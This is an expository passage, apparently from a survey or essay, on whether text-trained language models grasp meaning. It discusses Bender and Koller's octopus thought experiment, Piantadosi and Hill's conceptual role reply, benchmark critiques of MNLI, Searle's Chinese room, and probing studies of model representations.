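The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it can send the sort of praise B used to send, and A takes this as a sensible reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus fails because it can't connect the words to objects and work out what to do with them. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies made sense only because A supplied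 the meaning.

Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots can give relevant advice about bears, which weakens the story as a prediction. It doesn't refute the argument, because developers usually train these systems on more than text alone, including people's ratings of their answers and often images and the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that such data could supply some meaning.

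They also exempt models trained on benchmark data from their argument. MNLI labels record how the meanings of two sentences are related, which is information beyond form, so a model might learn some aspects of meaning from them. Their argument is therefore about what a model can learn from pretraining on text. BERT's MNLI score could not settle it even if the dataset had no faults, because BERT is fine-tuned on MNLI's labels before it is tested.

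Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings but refer to no object. Even "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of glass or be bigger than a house, and we would still recognise it by its role, which is to be bought and attached to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery.

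Text can reveal such relations because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a finding that a model trained only on text recovers much of the geometry of colours, giving similar vectors to colours that look alike. In another study, language models could match words to the real things they refer to after a few examples.

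The second result partly supports both sides, because it suggests that the models had learned most of the structure from text but still needed examples to connect it to the world. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that language models have part of what people mean by words. The octopus can know something about coconuts without knowing what they look like, just as people knew a good deal about water before they knew its chemical composition. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether such partial knowledge counts as meaning or only as what Bender and Koller call a reflection of meaning.

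*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has used his name, and language models may gain the ability to refer from the same community. The survey also cites a 2022 poll of language-technology researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

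### Objections that better data can't answer

Wrong labels, artefacts, narrow samples and leaked items are faults of particular datasets, and researchers can look for them and correct them, at least in part. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new pairs avoided several of these faults, and the models still did well on those pairs. Criticisms of MNLI don't justify dismissing that result, but it supports a claim only about simple inferences in English.

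Raji and colleagues' objection applies to any fixed dataset treated as a measure of general ability, however clean the data, but not to behavioural testing in general. They recommend test suites for specific skills, audits and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, all of which depend on observing what the system does.

Bender and Koller still treat behaviour as relevant. They predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep producing new communicative intents that no stock of memorised replies could cover. If a text-only system kept handling new situations of every kind, their position would be much harder to defend. A high score on one benchmark is weak evidence against their position, since they expect such systems to do well on tests that tolerate some errors.

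The philosopher John Searle raised an objection that would apply to any behavioural test. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle concludes that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Because he assumes perfect answers, no improvement in a test can meet the objection, and the objection gives no reason to trust one benchmark less than another.

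Under conceptual role theory, behaviour is also limited evidence of understanding, though the limit is less severe. If meaning lies in the relations between a system's internal states, correct answers are only indirect evidence that the right relations exist, so researchers have to examine the states themselves. Ellie Pavlick argues that studies of representations should settle whether language models have what grounding is supposed to provide. Like syntactic probes, such studies may find relations that are present in the vectors but do not affect what the model writes.
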